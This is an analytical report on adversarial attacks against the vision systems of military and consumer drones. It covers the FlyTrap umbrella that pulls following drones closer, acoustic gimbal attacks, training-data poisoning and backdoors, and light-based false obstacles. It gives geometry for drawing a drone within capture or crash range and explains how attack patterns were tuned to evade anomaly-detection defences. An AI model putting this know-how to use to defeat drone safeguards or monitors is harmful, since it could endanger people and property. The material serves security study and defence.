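# Security of AI-guided military drones against adversarial manipulation of their perception

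## How a drone sees, and how its sight can be manipulated

An AI-guided military drone is an unmanned aircraft whose onboard software can recognise, follow or steer towards objects in its camera images. In many of them, a person still flies most of the route and picks the target, and the software takes over when the person can no longer steer. Russia and Ukraine have both put growing effort into machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

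Adversarial manipulation means altering what a drone's sensors detect or what its training data contain so that its software draws a wrong conclusion. University researchers have done this to civilian drones in several ways. There is much less evidence about military drones. On its page for the *SABER* test programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems largely unknown.

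### Jamming, and why drones carry their own vision

A remotely piloted drone normally depends on two kinds of radio signal: the link to its pilot and the satellite signals that give its position. Jamming drowns out either signal by broadcasting strong radio energy on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or position within 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment that covers far wider areas. The portable jammers cut the link during the drone's final approach, when the pilot most needs it.

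A camera needs no incoming radio signal, so a drone can use one to steer despite jamming. With target lock, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps flying at that object after the link fails, as the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains. Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre back to the pilot, a method Russia began using in spring 2024, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. The fibre lets the pilot steer by sight until the end, whereas target lock leaves the last part of the flight to onboard vision software, so anything that misleads the software also misdirects the weapon.

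The operator is also less likely to notice manipulation than jamming. Operators can see when a link is jammed, and one widely used Ukrainian targeting module even displays the signal-to-noise ratio, which CSIS says drops close to or below zero under heavy interference. A manipulated image can make the software return a wrong answer with high confidence while the link, motors and camera all work normally.

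### From camera image to steering command

The perception stack is the chain of sensors and software that turns images into estimates of what is in view and where it is. For example, a single frame from a drone's camera might show a person walking across a field.

A detector processes the frame first. It is a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers training has adjusted until its outputs fit a large set of labelled example images. It returns a bounding box (a rectangle around the person), a label and a confidence score. It processes each frame separately and keeps no record of earlier ones.

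A tracker follows the same object from one frame to the next. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in drones that follow people. Once the user has selected a person, the software stores that piece of the image as a template. In each later frame, the tracker proposes several boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height and a score for how well it matches the template, and chooses the box with the highest score. Because the tracker computes only resemblance to the template, it does not need a label for the object and can follow a truck or a dog just as well.

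The box then has to yield a position. The distance between the centre of the box and the centre of the image shows how far to the side the object lies, and the size of the box is a cue to how far away it is, as *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) summarises the usual method. Size works as a cue because of the pinhole camera relation:

p = f·s/d

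An object's size in the image, in pixels, is p = f·s/d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, s the object's real size and d its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall measures 180 pixels at 10 metres and 90 pixels at 20 metres. Software that knows or assumes the object's real size can calculate its distance as d = f·s/p.

Xie and colleagues report that most tracking drones in use skip that calculation and steer directly by the box. The drone turns, slides sideways or changes height to keep the box in the middle of the frame. It flies forward when the box shrinks and backward when the box grows. Each command goes to the flight controller, which carries it out while keeping the aircraft stable. The camera then captures the next frame from a slightly different place.

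Suppose something makes the tracker draw the box at half its proper height. The person still stands 10 metres away, but the box measures 90 pixels, as it would for a person at 20 metres, so the drone flies forward. If the box stays at half its proper height as the drone approaches, it reaches the original 180 pixels only at 5 metres, where the drone stops. The drone does this even though every component after the tracker works as designed. Xie and colleagues used this principle in a patterned umbrella that lures a following drone towards the person holding it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes more generally how false visual input passes from detection, tracking and depth estimates into navigation and control.

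### Following, striking and finding the way

The effect of a false bounding box depends on what the drone uses the box for. A drone that follows an object at a set distance uses the size of the box to control its forward motion. Some of the military technology comes from consumer products. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that it first developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military use.

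A strike drone can run a similar tracker, but it steers to centre the box in the image and lets the box grow until impact, rather than keeping a set distance, as in the interception flights in *A Fast Initialization Method for Neural Network Controllers* (2025). A shrunken box would pull a follow drone closer but should have little effect on a strike drone, which is already closing on its target. A box in the wrong place or around the wrong object matters much more. In some strike drones, software also recognises the target. Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), describes drones that an operator flies to a designated area, where onboard software identifies military equipment, places a tracking marker on it and steers the final dive.

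A drone can also use its camera to find its way without satellite navigation, a separate task that needs no target. One method, visual-inertial odometry, estimates small displacements from the apparent movement of the ground between frames and readings from motion sensors, then adds them up to get a position relative to the starting point. The errors add up too, and *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) notes that they produce significant drift over a long flight. Comparing the camera's view with a stored map corrects this drift. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, a neural network on one drone used in Ukraine compares the view with satellite images and can correct the drone's position when it recognises a pattern such as a crossroads. *NGPS* (2026) describes a system that also matches views to satellite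 images, from heights of 60 to 150 metres.

A map can greatly improve a drone's estimate of its position. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) reports competition flights in which odometry with a compass had a root-mean-square error of up to 53 metres. Correction against a map of terrain heights reduced the error to below 11 metres. A pattern painted on a truck has no obvious effect on this kind of vision. To give the drone a false position, an attacker would have to change how the ground looks to it, interfere with its motion sensors or tamper with the stored map.

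### Why a network misreads what a person reads easily

Training teaches a network to label its example images correctly, but does not require it to use the features that people use. Researchers showed more than a decade ago that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and nobody has yet built a network as robust as human vision.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network. Its experiments largely use small colour pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers and so a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats, for example, vary in only about 10 to 20 independent directions in that space, while all the images that a standard network labels "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence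 vary in about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to a person. But because they extend in nearly every direction, a picture of a truck always has some "cat" image close by, and a small, well-chosen change is enough to reach it. The network labelled 94.78 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, but none correctly under attack.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attack better, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The networks also classified whole images, which is a different task from detecting vehicles from the air.

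*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates two causes of such errors. Some attacks exploit features that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to a person. Others exploit irregular blind spots in one particular trained model. The difference matters to an attacker who cannot inspect the drone's software. Two models trained on similar pictures may well have learned the same features, but there is less reason to expect them to share a blind spot.

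On a battlefield, the pattern used to fool a drone can be plainly visible. But it has to work after printing and at the distances, angles and light levels at which the drone sees it, which is hard to achieve. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST, that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attack has to succeed in many candidate boxes at different scales.

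Networks can also fail without an attacker when an image is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the examples on which the model was trained because the season, the camera or the landscape has changed. CSIS recounts that early in the full-scale invasion, a team at Ukraine's defence ministry had models trained on footage from fixed roadside cameras. Those models lost much of their value when the Russian columns withdrew from the north and the useful footage came from drones instead, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. An enemy can cause the same kind of failure deliberately with netting or paint, without any computation.

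### Four routes to a false reading

The most direct way to manipulate a drone's sight is to alter the scene by putting something in front of the camera, such as a printed pattern, a projected image or a decoy. The attacker doesn't need access to the aircraft and only has to guess where the camera will point.

An attacker can corrupt a sensor's measurements without changing the scene. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) does this with sound. Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel out the aircraft's movements. Sound at a suitable frequency makes the gyroscope register motion that is not happening, and the camera swings as the gimbal compensates. Trackers rely on objects moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so the sudden swing can make the tracker switch to a similar object nearby. In simulation the attack disrupted tracking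 in 93.6 per cent of trials, with the tracker switching to the wrong object in 75.0 per cent and losing the target in 18.6 per cent. In bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the overall rate was 95.5 per cent. The attack would be hard to carry out against a military drone in flight, because the attacker needs an identical gimbal to study beforehand and live measurements of the drone and the people below. Its most reliable form also requires a device hidden on the aircraft.

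Long before take-off, an attacker can poison a drone's model by inserting or changing training examples so that the finished model makes errors. One form of poisoning is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen mark appears in the image. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list, including a chatbot and a spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from material outsiders could supply. Military models partly resemble these systems. According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain theirs on recent operational data. The enemy can influence what that footage shows, but not how Ukrainian annotators label it.

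An attacker may reconstruct a drone's vision model by sending it many images and recording its outputs, or may recover the software from a captured aircraft. Copying the model does not by itself mislead a drone, but Vassilev and colleagues describe it as often a step towards other attacks, because the attacker can test them on the copy first.

How much the attacker knows therefore affects what an experiment can show. A white-box attack is designed with full access to the target model, and researchers study it mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. A black-box attack is designed without that access, at most by submitting images and observing the outputs, and is usually the more realistic test. Transfer falls between the two and means that an attack designed on one model succeeds against a different one. The attacker develops a pattern on a substitute model and hopes that the target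 has the same weakness. Keeping a military model secret protects it less if the substitute is closely related to it, and the Kyiv Independent reports that much of the vision software on Ukrainian drones draws on free, public models such as YOLOv8.

Results also depend on whether the drone was free to react. Many experiments run a model over recorded video and count the frames in which it errs. In a closed-loop test, the drone's reaction to a false reading changes what it sees next, so the results can be very different. As a drone flies towards a pattern, the pattern fills more of the image and the viewing angle shifts, so an attack that works in most recorded frames may stop working partway through the approach. Conversely, an error too small to count in any single frame can carry the drone steadily off course if each new image repeats it.

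## An umbrella that draws a following drone towards it

In February 2026, nine researchers at the University of California, Irvine, presented an attack on follow drones, called FlyTrap, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in San Diego. The person the drone is following opens an umbrella with an adversarial pattern. The tracker then draws its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the drone flies closer to compensate for the smaller box. Xie and colleagues call this distance-pulling. In outdoor flights it worked on three consumer drones without any access to their software, but only with one of the umbrellas the team tried on them.

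### From losing the target to moving the drone

Attacks on trackers predate FlyTrap by several years, and many have been carried out only on recorded video. The attacker adds a faint disturbance to each frame and measures how far the tracker's box strays. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), which deals with trackers for drones, still defines the task as maximizing the gap between the predicted box and the true one while keeping the change to the image too small to see. Such work can show that a tracker is fragile, but the attacker has to alter the frames after the camera has captured them, which a person on the ground cannot do.

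Other groups put the disturbance into the scene itself. Xie and colleagues describe attempts that used a television screen in 2019, printed paper in 2021, and a projector in 2022, when AttrackZone shifted a tracker's bounding box. None of these suits outdoor use, because a sheet of paper is barely visible from a drone's height, a television is awkward to carry, and a projector depends on the light and needs a flat surface nearby. Li and colleagues, who attack the camera mount with sound, add that projector attacks computed in real time work poorly under delays and the uncertainties of a real scene.

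The earlier attacks also aimed only to make the tracker lose its object or drift away from it, which an operator can often undo by selecting the target again. A drone drawn within reach of a net gun may be lost permanently, and whoever catches it can examine its software and perhaps identify its pilot. Even if the drone isn't captured, flying closer brings it within range of other attacks on its sensors.

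An umbrella is practical for this attack because it is large and nearly flat, needs no power and folds away, and the person holding it can point it at the drone. It also doesn't attract much attention. In the team's survey of 200 people in the United States, 158 saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and ten picked the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious of nine designs.

### How a smaller box shortens the distance

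Suppose a follow drone normally keeps a distance d0 from a person of height s_h. By the pinhole relation, the person's box is f·s_h/d0 pixels tall, and the drone will try to keep it that way. Now the person opens an umbrella of width s_u, and the tracker draws its box across only a fraction k of that width. At a distance d, the false box measures k·f·s_u/d pixels. The drone flies forward until the two sizes agree:

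k·f·s_u/d = f·s_h/d0

The focal length cancels out. With λ standing for s_u/s_h, the size of the umbrella relative to the person, the new distance is

d = λ·k·d0

If a drone follows at 12 metres, the person is 1.8 metres tall and the umbrella is 1.2 metres across, λ is two-thirds. When the tracker's box spans half the umbrella, the drone stops at 12 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 4 metres. When the box spans three-quarters of the umbrella, it stops at 6 metres. To bring the drone within half a metre, where the holder can hit it, the box would have to shrink to a sixteenth of the umbrella's width, or 7.5 centimetres.

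Because the formula gives a ratio, a drone that follows from farther away also stops farther away. Xie and colleagues worked with distances of up to about 20 metres, which is typical for consumer drones that follow people. They mention a police drone with a zoom lens that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. A drone following at that distance and fooled by the same half-width box would stop 83 metres away, far beyond the reach of any net gun.

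The formula also shows why causing a crash is much harder than shortening the following distance. If the tracker always settles on the same patch of the umbrella, k stays constant, and the drone moves in once and then holds its new position. To keep the drone coming, k has to keep falling as the camera gets closer and resolves finer detail. The team therefore computed some patterns for a whole simulated approach instead of a single distance, a method it calls progressive distance-pulling. For one tracker, this method produced a cascade of shapes, and the tracker's box keeps shrinking as the camera approaches. Without the progressive step, the pattern for the same tracker looked roughly like a standing person, and the box stays on that figure at every distance.

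Xie and colleagues define their shrink rate as the area of the box divided by the area of the umbrella, but they derive the distance from lengths. They treat a box of half the umbrella's area as enough to halve the following distance. Leaving λ aside, the geometry requires a quarter of the area. A box with half the umbrella's area and the same proportions has sides 0.71 times as long (the square root of one half), so the drone in the example above would stop at 5.7 metres, not 4. (One sentence of the conference version also multiplies by λ where the proof divides by it, but the extended version corrects this.) The mismatch doesn't affect the distances the team measured outdoors. The scores from recorded video do use area, however, so anyone who reads them as lengths will overestimate how strongly the umbrella draws the drone in.

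The drone's response also depends on whether it compares the area or the height of the box around its target. The team's home-built drone uses the area to work out its forward movement. A box around a standing person is tall and narrow, perhaps 1.8 by 0.6 metres, while a box around the whole umbrella is roughly square and has a larger area. If the tracker simply switched from the person to the whole umbrella, a drone following at 12 metres would back away to almost 14 metres if it compared areas, but move in to 8 metres if it compared heights. An outsider cannot easily tell which rule a commercial product follows.

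### Scores on recorded video

For the first tests, the team filmed four people on grass, car parks, bare ground and a road, and kept 25 videos with 13,594 frames for evaluation. In each video the person opens an umbrella, and software then adds the pattern to it. The team tested the attack on four open-source trackers. MixFormer uses a transformer, a recent network design that can directly relate distant parts of an image. The other three are versions of SiamRPN, a lighter tracker built on convolutional networks, which work up from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

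A frame counts as a success if the box covers less than a set share of the umbrella's area, lies entirely within the umbrella and has a confidence score above a set level. The last condition is included because flight software ignores boxes with low confidence scores. The team repeated the count with both limits at every step from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. The progressive umbrellas scored 53.6 per cent on this measure. According to the paper, a pattern that shrank the box to half the umbrella's area in every frame would score only about 50 per cent, so the score is not the share of frames in which the attack works.

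For comparison, the team used an umbrella bearing a photograph of the person, which anyone could order from a print shop. These are the averages across the four trackers:

| Test videos | Photograph on the umbrella | Progressive FlyTrap pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same person and place as in training | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

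The pattern scored higher in a new place than in a familiar one. There is no obvious reason for this, and each row is based on only six or seven videos, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The fall to 34.0 per cent when both person and place are new is too large to dismiss in the same way. Someone ordering an umbrella for themselves can supply their own pictures, so the pattern only has to work in new places. An umbrella meant for many different people would have to work when both the person and the place are new.

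The scores behind these averages also varied widely between trackers. The progressive pattern scored 78.7 per cent against MixFormer but 35.6 per cent against the SiamRPN version with the oldest network, slightly worse than the photograph's 37.2. Patterns without the progressive step averaged 33.9 per cent, also below the photograph. Computed patterns are therefore not always better than an ordinary picture, and any advantage comes from preparing for the drone's whole approach.

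That advantage largely disappears when the attacker has the wrong model. When the team tried each pattern on the trackers it had not been computed for, the progressive patterns averaged 4.0 per cent and those without the progressive step 13.1 per cent. The best of them, the human-shaped pattern for MixFormer, averaged 18.2 per cent. A human shape would be expected to transfer best, since any tracker that can follow people should respond to one. The cascade seems to depend on peculiarities of the model it was computed for. An attacker without access to the drone's software therefore has to give up the patterns that would bring the drone closest.

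### A drone that never took off

The paper's introduction reports a 100 per cent success rate in pulling a drone close enough for capture, sensor attacks or a crash. The team built the test drone from a commercial kit with an onboard computer and a camera, and ran the same four trackers on it. Instead of flying it, an experimenter carried it towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size, and the team recorded the distance at that point as the result. They did this for safety and to make distances easier to measure.

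The team did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. It counted a distance of 9 metres or less, the range of a net gun, as a capture. It counted 6 metres or less as close enough for an attack that shines light into a drone's stereo cameras, and half a metre or less as a crash. Every umbrella scored 100 per cent for capture, but if the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 metres, and only the other three could have produced a failure. The 6-metre start also met the threshold for the light attack from the outset. One SiamRPN umbrella failed to draw the drone within 6 metres in a single run, and the others succeeded every time.

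The crash results are much better evidence, because no run began near half a metre. The team had progressive umbrellas for two of the trackers, and both brought the drone to within half a metre in all seven runs. The four umbrellas without the progressive step never did. This agrees with the formula, under which the drone keeps approaching as long as k keeps falling but stops short if k stays fixed. Seven runs are still very few, and a perfect record is statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 60 per cent.

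The conditions favoured the attack, because the team had full access to the trackers and used the same person and place as in the training videos. The false box also changed what the camera saw next only because a person carried the drone through the movements that flight software would have commanded. A flying drone tilts when it accelerates, shakes in the wind and can lose its target. It can also build up speed and overshoot, which would make a crash more likely. A test with a carried drone cannot show which of these effects matters more.

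In other tests, the team filmed printed umbrellas with a high-resolution phone camera. The tracker's box still shrank at 20 metres, and with some umbrellas at 30 or 40. The team studied angles only in simulation, where the effect held when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera but was much weaker by 30 degrees.

### Three consumer drones in flight

The team then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1. Xie told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), that the team picked them because they are state of the art for consumer drones and have a large share of the market. The Mini began 12 metres from the person, while the two lighter drones have a factory setting of about 2 metres. An observer walked beside the flight path and took a reading from ground markers, which the team combined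 with the drone's height to calculate the distance.

The Mini came within 9 metres in six of its ten flights and within 6 metres in three, and it never crashed. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. With so few flights, the success rates are uncertain. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. These flights are still the most important evidence in the study, because they were real flights by products whose software the team could not inspect. The team also used its net gun to catch a Mini that the umbrella had drawn in.

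A recording of the Mini's control screen supports the explanation, showing the tracking box jump to a small part of the umbrella. Three successive readings on the poster by Xie and colleagues show the drone accelerating towards the umbrella. Its horizontal speed rises from 0.8 to 2.3 and then 5.0 metres per second, while its height falls from 7.3 to 6.8 and then 5.3 metres.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the small drones crashed and the Mini did not because the small ones lack a check on the state of the tracking that more advanced models have. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, points out that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors, so it has nothing on board to check the camera against. Geometry may also explain much of the difference. With the umbrella and person of the earlier example, a drone that starts at 2 metres reaches half a metre once the box has shrunk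 to three-eighths of the umbrella's width. From 12 metres, the box would have to shrink to a sixteenth. A pattern that holds the box at one size could easily draw a drone in from 2 metres but not from 12. Since no drone flew from both distances, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The only umbrella that fooled the commercial drones was the human-shaped one made for MixFormer, without the progressive step. The umbrellas that failed carried patterns computed for the SiamRPN trackers, and Xie and colleagues suspect that patterns made against convolutional networks transfer less well. The team did not set out to test the progressive step on commercial products, and it reports no results there for the progressive umbrellas that had brought the carried drone to within half a metre. UC Irvine's (2026) announcement of the study lists both progressive distance-pulling and the three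 products the method fooled, but the umbrella that fooled them did not use progressive distance-pulling. Nobody has yet shown a pattern that draws a commercial drone all the way in from 12 metres.

It is also unclear why that umbrella worked. None of the drones reacted to a plain black one in ten tests, so hiding behind an umbrella is not enough. Another printed pattern with a similar distribution of brightness also failed, which makes colour an unlikely cause. But the team reports no flights of these drones against an umbrella with an ordinary photograph of a person on it, which would be the most useful comparison. On recorded video, the photograph scored 46.3 per cent against MixFormer and the human-shaped pattern 42.0. The commercial drones may well have responded to a small human figure as such, with the computation contributing little.

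The answer would change what the result means. An adversarial pattern in the strict sense exploits a weakness in a particular kind of model, which a manufacturer might hope to train away. A small picture of a person is closer to a decoy, and would work for a reason unrelated to MixFormer. The commercial drones may well not use MixFormer anyway, since Li and colleagues note that transformer trackers are often too demanding to run on a drone. To defend against a decoy, a manufacturer would have to teach its software to tell a person from a picture of one, at a distance and in a fraction of a second.

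### Checks for an inconsistent picture

Several research groups have proposed catching such attacks by checking whether a model's output is consistent with other evidence. A box that changes shape oddly, or a person without a plausible posture, would raise an alarm. Xie and colleagues tested FlyTrap against three defences of this kind, which other researchers had designed for other vision systems, such as those of self-driving cars. For two of them, the team also computed new patterns that took the defence into account.

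PercepGuard, a defence from 2023, classifies the object in a box by how the box's shape and position have changed over the last ten frames, and raises an alarm if the result is not a pedestrian. The alarm rate was 0.7 per cent during ordinary following and 60.7 per cent with the original patterns. It fell to 2.8 per cent when the team recomputed the patterns to keep the false box in human proportions. This clearly defeated the defence, which is unsurprising because a tracker should return a small box with a person's proportions for somebody farther away.

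VOGUES, from 2024, is harder to satisfy because it uses other models to check the tracker. A detector has to find an object in roughly the same place as the tracker, and another network estimates the person's posture to check that it changes naturally over time. The alarm rate was 3.7 per cent in ordinary following and 88.8 per cent with the original patterns, and the adapted patterns reduced it to 52.4 per cent. Xie and colleagues count this as a success for the attack because an ordinary umbrella set off the alarm at a rate of 66.3 per cent. Their argument is reasonable, since a drone that raises an alarm at every umbrella is of little use in the rain. But an alarm rate above one half means that the attack is still often detected. If a false alarm only makes the drone hover and request instructions from its operator, an owner who cares more about losing the drone than about losing sight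 of the person might accept many false alarms.

The VOGUES result has other weaknesses. The adapted patterns did best against MixFormer, with an alarm rate of 32.4 per cent, but against one SiamRPN version they set off the alarm more often than an ordinary umbrella did, at 77.9 per cent compared with 75.6. The original VOGUES might also have done better or worse than the version the Irvine team tested. Its network for judging posture over time had not been released, so the team trained its own on a public collection of videos of human actions. The team also had to adapt VOGUES, which was designed for software that follows many objects at once, to a tracker that follows one.

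VisionGuard, also from 2024, monitors the vehicle's movement instead of the image. It predicts the next movement from recent ones and raises an alarm when the actual movement differs too much from the prediction. The team tested it only in a flight simulator, with the drone and the person moving along a single line. They fitted the prediction to one normal sequence, then tested it on another normal sequence and one attack, each about 13 seconds long. The attack did not set off the alarm at any threshold they tried, including those at which normal following did.

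One simulated attack is thin evidence, but the argument behind it is sound. VisionGuard relies on attacks taking effect in some frames and not in others, which makes the vehicle jerk. Attacks on detectors often do this. A tracker, however, carries its result over from frame to frame, and a drone drawn in gradually moves much as it would when following a person who is walking away. Real attacks may not always be this smooth. VisionGuard might have flagged the Mini that reached 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5, but nobody has run it on that flight.

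Adapting the patterns to evade the defences weakened the attack only slightly. Against MixFormer, the score on recorded video fell from 78.7 per cent to 76.8 for the PercepGuard version and 69.4 for the VOGUES version. But the team had access to the tracker, and for VOGUES it also optimised against a detector and a posture model. It reports no flights of commercial drones with a defence switched on. Fooling several unknown models with one umbrella would be much harder, because the patterns transferred poorly even to one.

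None of the three defences measures the distance to the person, although the attack's only effect is to make the drone misjudge it. In the worked example, the drone moves from 12 metres away to 4 as if the person had retreated 8 metres, but the umbrella has not moved. A depth sensor would detect this error directly, and software could in principle detect it by comparing the box with the ground around it. DroneXL suggests checking the camera against depth sensors, satellite positioning or motion data before the drone acts, but adds that this is not trivial on light consumer hardware. Motion data alone would probably not be enough, because the drone really does move forward, just as it would when following someone who is walking away.

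Making the tracker more robust seems further off. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) for trackers of this kind, and no method that guarantees a bound on a tracker's error. One earlier defence for trackers cleans each image through repeated calculation, but it targets faint disturbances, not printed patterns. It is also slow, and a drone that processes fewer frames per second is more likely to lose the person.

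### Replies and later attacks

The team informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described "as our products are not intended for military purposes", and did not mention a fix. This reason is inadequate because the paper is mostly about police work, border surveillance and stalking, and DJI's own statement lists public safety among the proper uses of its drones. HoverAir does not appear to have replied publicly. DroneXL doubts that a software patch would fix the problem, because the weakness is the assumption that the size of a box reveals a distance.

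The team fooled all three drones without knowing what software they ran, so a manufacturer cannot rely on secrecy alone. Xie said in the university's announcement that people should reconsider operating such drones in public or in critical security and law-enforcement settings, but ten flights by each of three consumer products are not enough evidence for such a broad conclusion. According to the announcement, the same umbrella could also help a stalking victim get rid of a drone.

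Later work in 2026 has done more to add new attacks on trackers than to test this one. The acoustic attack by Li and colleagues, which makes a drone follow the wrong person, jerks the camera around, so a check for sudden movement should be more likely to detect it than to detect a well-made umbrella. A defence that stops one of these attacks may therefore do nothing against the other. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* returned to invisible changes in the image.

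DroneXL predicted in February 2026 that someone would demonstrate a successor to FlyTrap on a military or police drone within six months. No such demonstration appears to have become public by early December. A surveillance drone that keeps its distance from a person or vehicle would be the most natural candidate, since a strike drone closes on its target anyway. But a surveillance drone may well watch from hundreds of metres away, and no one has published a test of a distance-pulling pattern at that range.

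## False obstacles and false positions

A drone can also use its cameras to avoid obstacles and to work out where it is, and an attacker can interfere with either without fooling a tracker. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) shone two bright lights at a consumer drone's stereo cameras and made it avoid an obstacle that did not exist. Some of these attacks work only from a few metres away, so Xie and colleagues treated a drone within 6 metres of their umbrella as exposed to DoubleStar.

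### How mismatched glare becomes a distance

A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different places in the left and right images, and a distant one at almost the same place. The software calculates depth from that difference, the disparity:

z = f·b/(p_l − p_r)

Here z is the distance to the object, f the focal length in pixels, b the gap between the two lenses, and p_l and p_r the object's horizontal positions in the left and right images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 4 metres away has a disparity of 21 pixels. Unlike the size of a bounding box, disparity gives a distance without assuming the object's size. But the software has to find the same point in both images by looking for similar shapes and colours.

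DoubleStar exploits that search. One light produces the strongest glare in the left image and the other produces the strongest glare in the right, and the software takes the two glares for a single object. The gap between the lights then counts towards the disparity. If the lights are a distance d apart and z metres from the drone, the gap adds f·d/z pixels, and the false distance is

z_false = z·b/(b + d)

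For lights 1 metre apart and 4 metres away, the extra disparity is 175 pixels. The total disparity is 196 pixels, which the software converts to a distance of 0.43 metres, so the drone reacts as if something were right in front of it.

Lens flare can also cause a mismatch. A strong light reflects between the surfaces inside a lens and leaves a greenish spot on the opposite side of the image, and the software may match the spots from the two cameras. At night, the attack sometimes worked even when both lights were outside the cameras' field of view.

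An attacker could make an obstacle appear but had limited control over where. Zhou and colleagues write that most of the false distances on the drone matched their calculations, but in their own figures the prediction fell within the recorded readings in only 13 of the 28 cases that produced a false reading. Those cases cover both arrangements for which they made predictions, by day and by night. For the arrangement described above, the prediction fell within the readings at seven of eight distances at night.

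### Ranges and flight tests

The drone was a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, whose obstacle avoidance reacts to anything closer than 6 metres. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted a false reading below 6 metres as a success, and achieved this from up to 13 metres away in the dark and 7 metres by day. Their abstract gives 15 metres at night and 8 by day, but with the lights 15 metres away in the dark, the drone registered an obstacle at 16 metres, which is too far away to make it brake. The team also fooled two standalone stereo cameras made for robots, the ZED and Intel's RealSense D415.

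"By day" here means at 4,000 lux, about the light of an overcast sky. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux. The attack could fail in stronger light because the cameras reduced their exposure and the background became clear enough to match correctly. The attack therefore does not require darkness, but bright sunshine would probably defeat it.

The paper gives no percentage success rates. The team tried each arrangement three times in every experiment, and even three successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 30 per cent.

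The flights demonstrated what a false obstacle could do. With the lights 7 metres away, the Phantom stopped and hovered even while the pilot pushed the throttle forward. In a mode that follows a subject and steers around obstacles, it drifted off in another direction, and it swung from side to side when the team shifted the lights. The attack also worked in rain, snow and a wind of 20 miles per hour, but the drone was flying at only 1 metre per second and 2 to 3 metres above the ground. At that speed, it takes 13 seconds to cover the attack's maximum range. At 20 metres per second, it would take about two-thirds of a second, and the attacker would have to keep the lights on both lenses throughout. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that speed and height can both make the attack fail.

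The researchers also ran simulations that inserted false distances directly into the data the flight software received. These show how a drone would respond to a false distance, but not whether light could produce it. Only simulations support a more serious possibility, that an attacker could make a real obstacle appear far away so that the drone crashes into it. In a separate test on images from the real attack, depth-estimating neural networks produced false distances in five of six combinations of image and network.

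The hardest part of DoubleStar is aiming at two small lenses. *Rolling in the Deep* (Guo and Tan, 2025) proposes an attack that avoids this, because the attacker only has to light a surface in the drone's view. Many camera sensors read an image row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves coloured stripes in the picture. If the two cameras are slightly misaligned or out of sync, the stripes differ between the images and cause errors in matching them. In one example, a surface 7 metres away appeared to be about 2 metres away, and in another, parts of the surface appeared tens of metres farther away than they were.

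Guo and Tan added computed stripes to pictures from a car's stereo cameras and ran the altered pictures through one depth network. The cameras were 54 centimetres apart, a much wider spacing than a small drone could easily carry. The study involved no flights and gives no maximum range, so it suggests an attack on drones more than it demonstrates one.

### Sound against gyroscopes and cameras

The acoustic attack by Li and colleagues exploits the way small gyroscopes measure rotation. Each contains a vibrating mass on springs. When the device turns, the mass moves sideways, and the chip converts that movement into a rate of rotation. Sound at the mass's natural frequency produces a similar movement. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) explains that a single steady tone makes the reading swing between positive and negative values.

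The vibration is far too fast for a motor to follow, but the chip samples it at much longer intervals. A vibration of frequency f, sampled f_s times a second, shows up in the data at

f_d = f − n·f_s

where n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. For example, 20,003 vibrations a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, look like a slow swing at 3 cycles a second. A motor can follow that easily.

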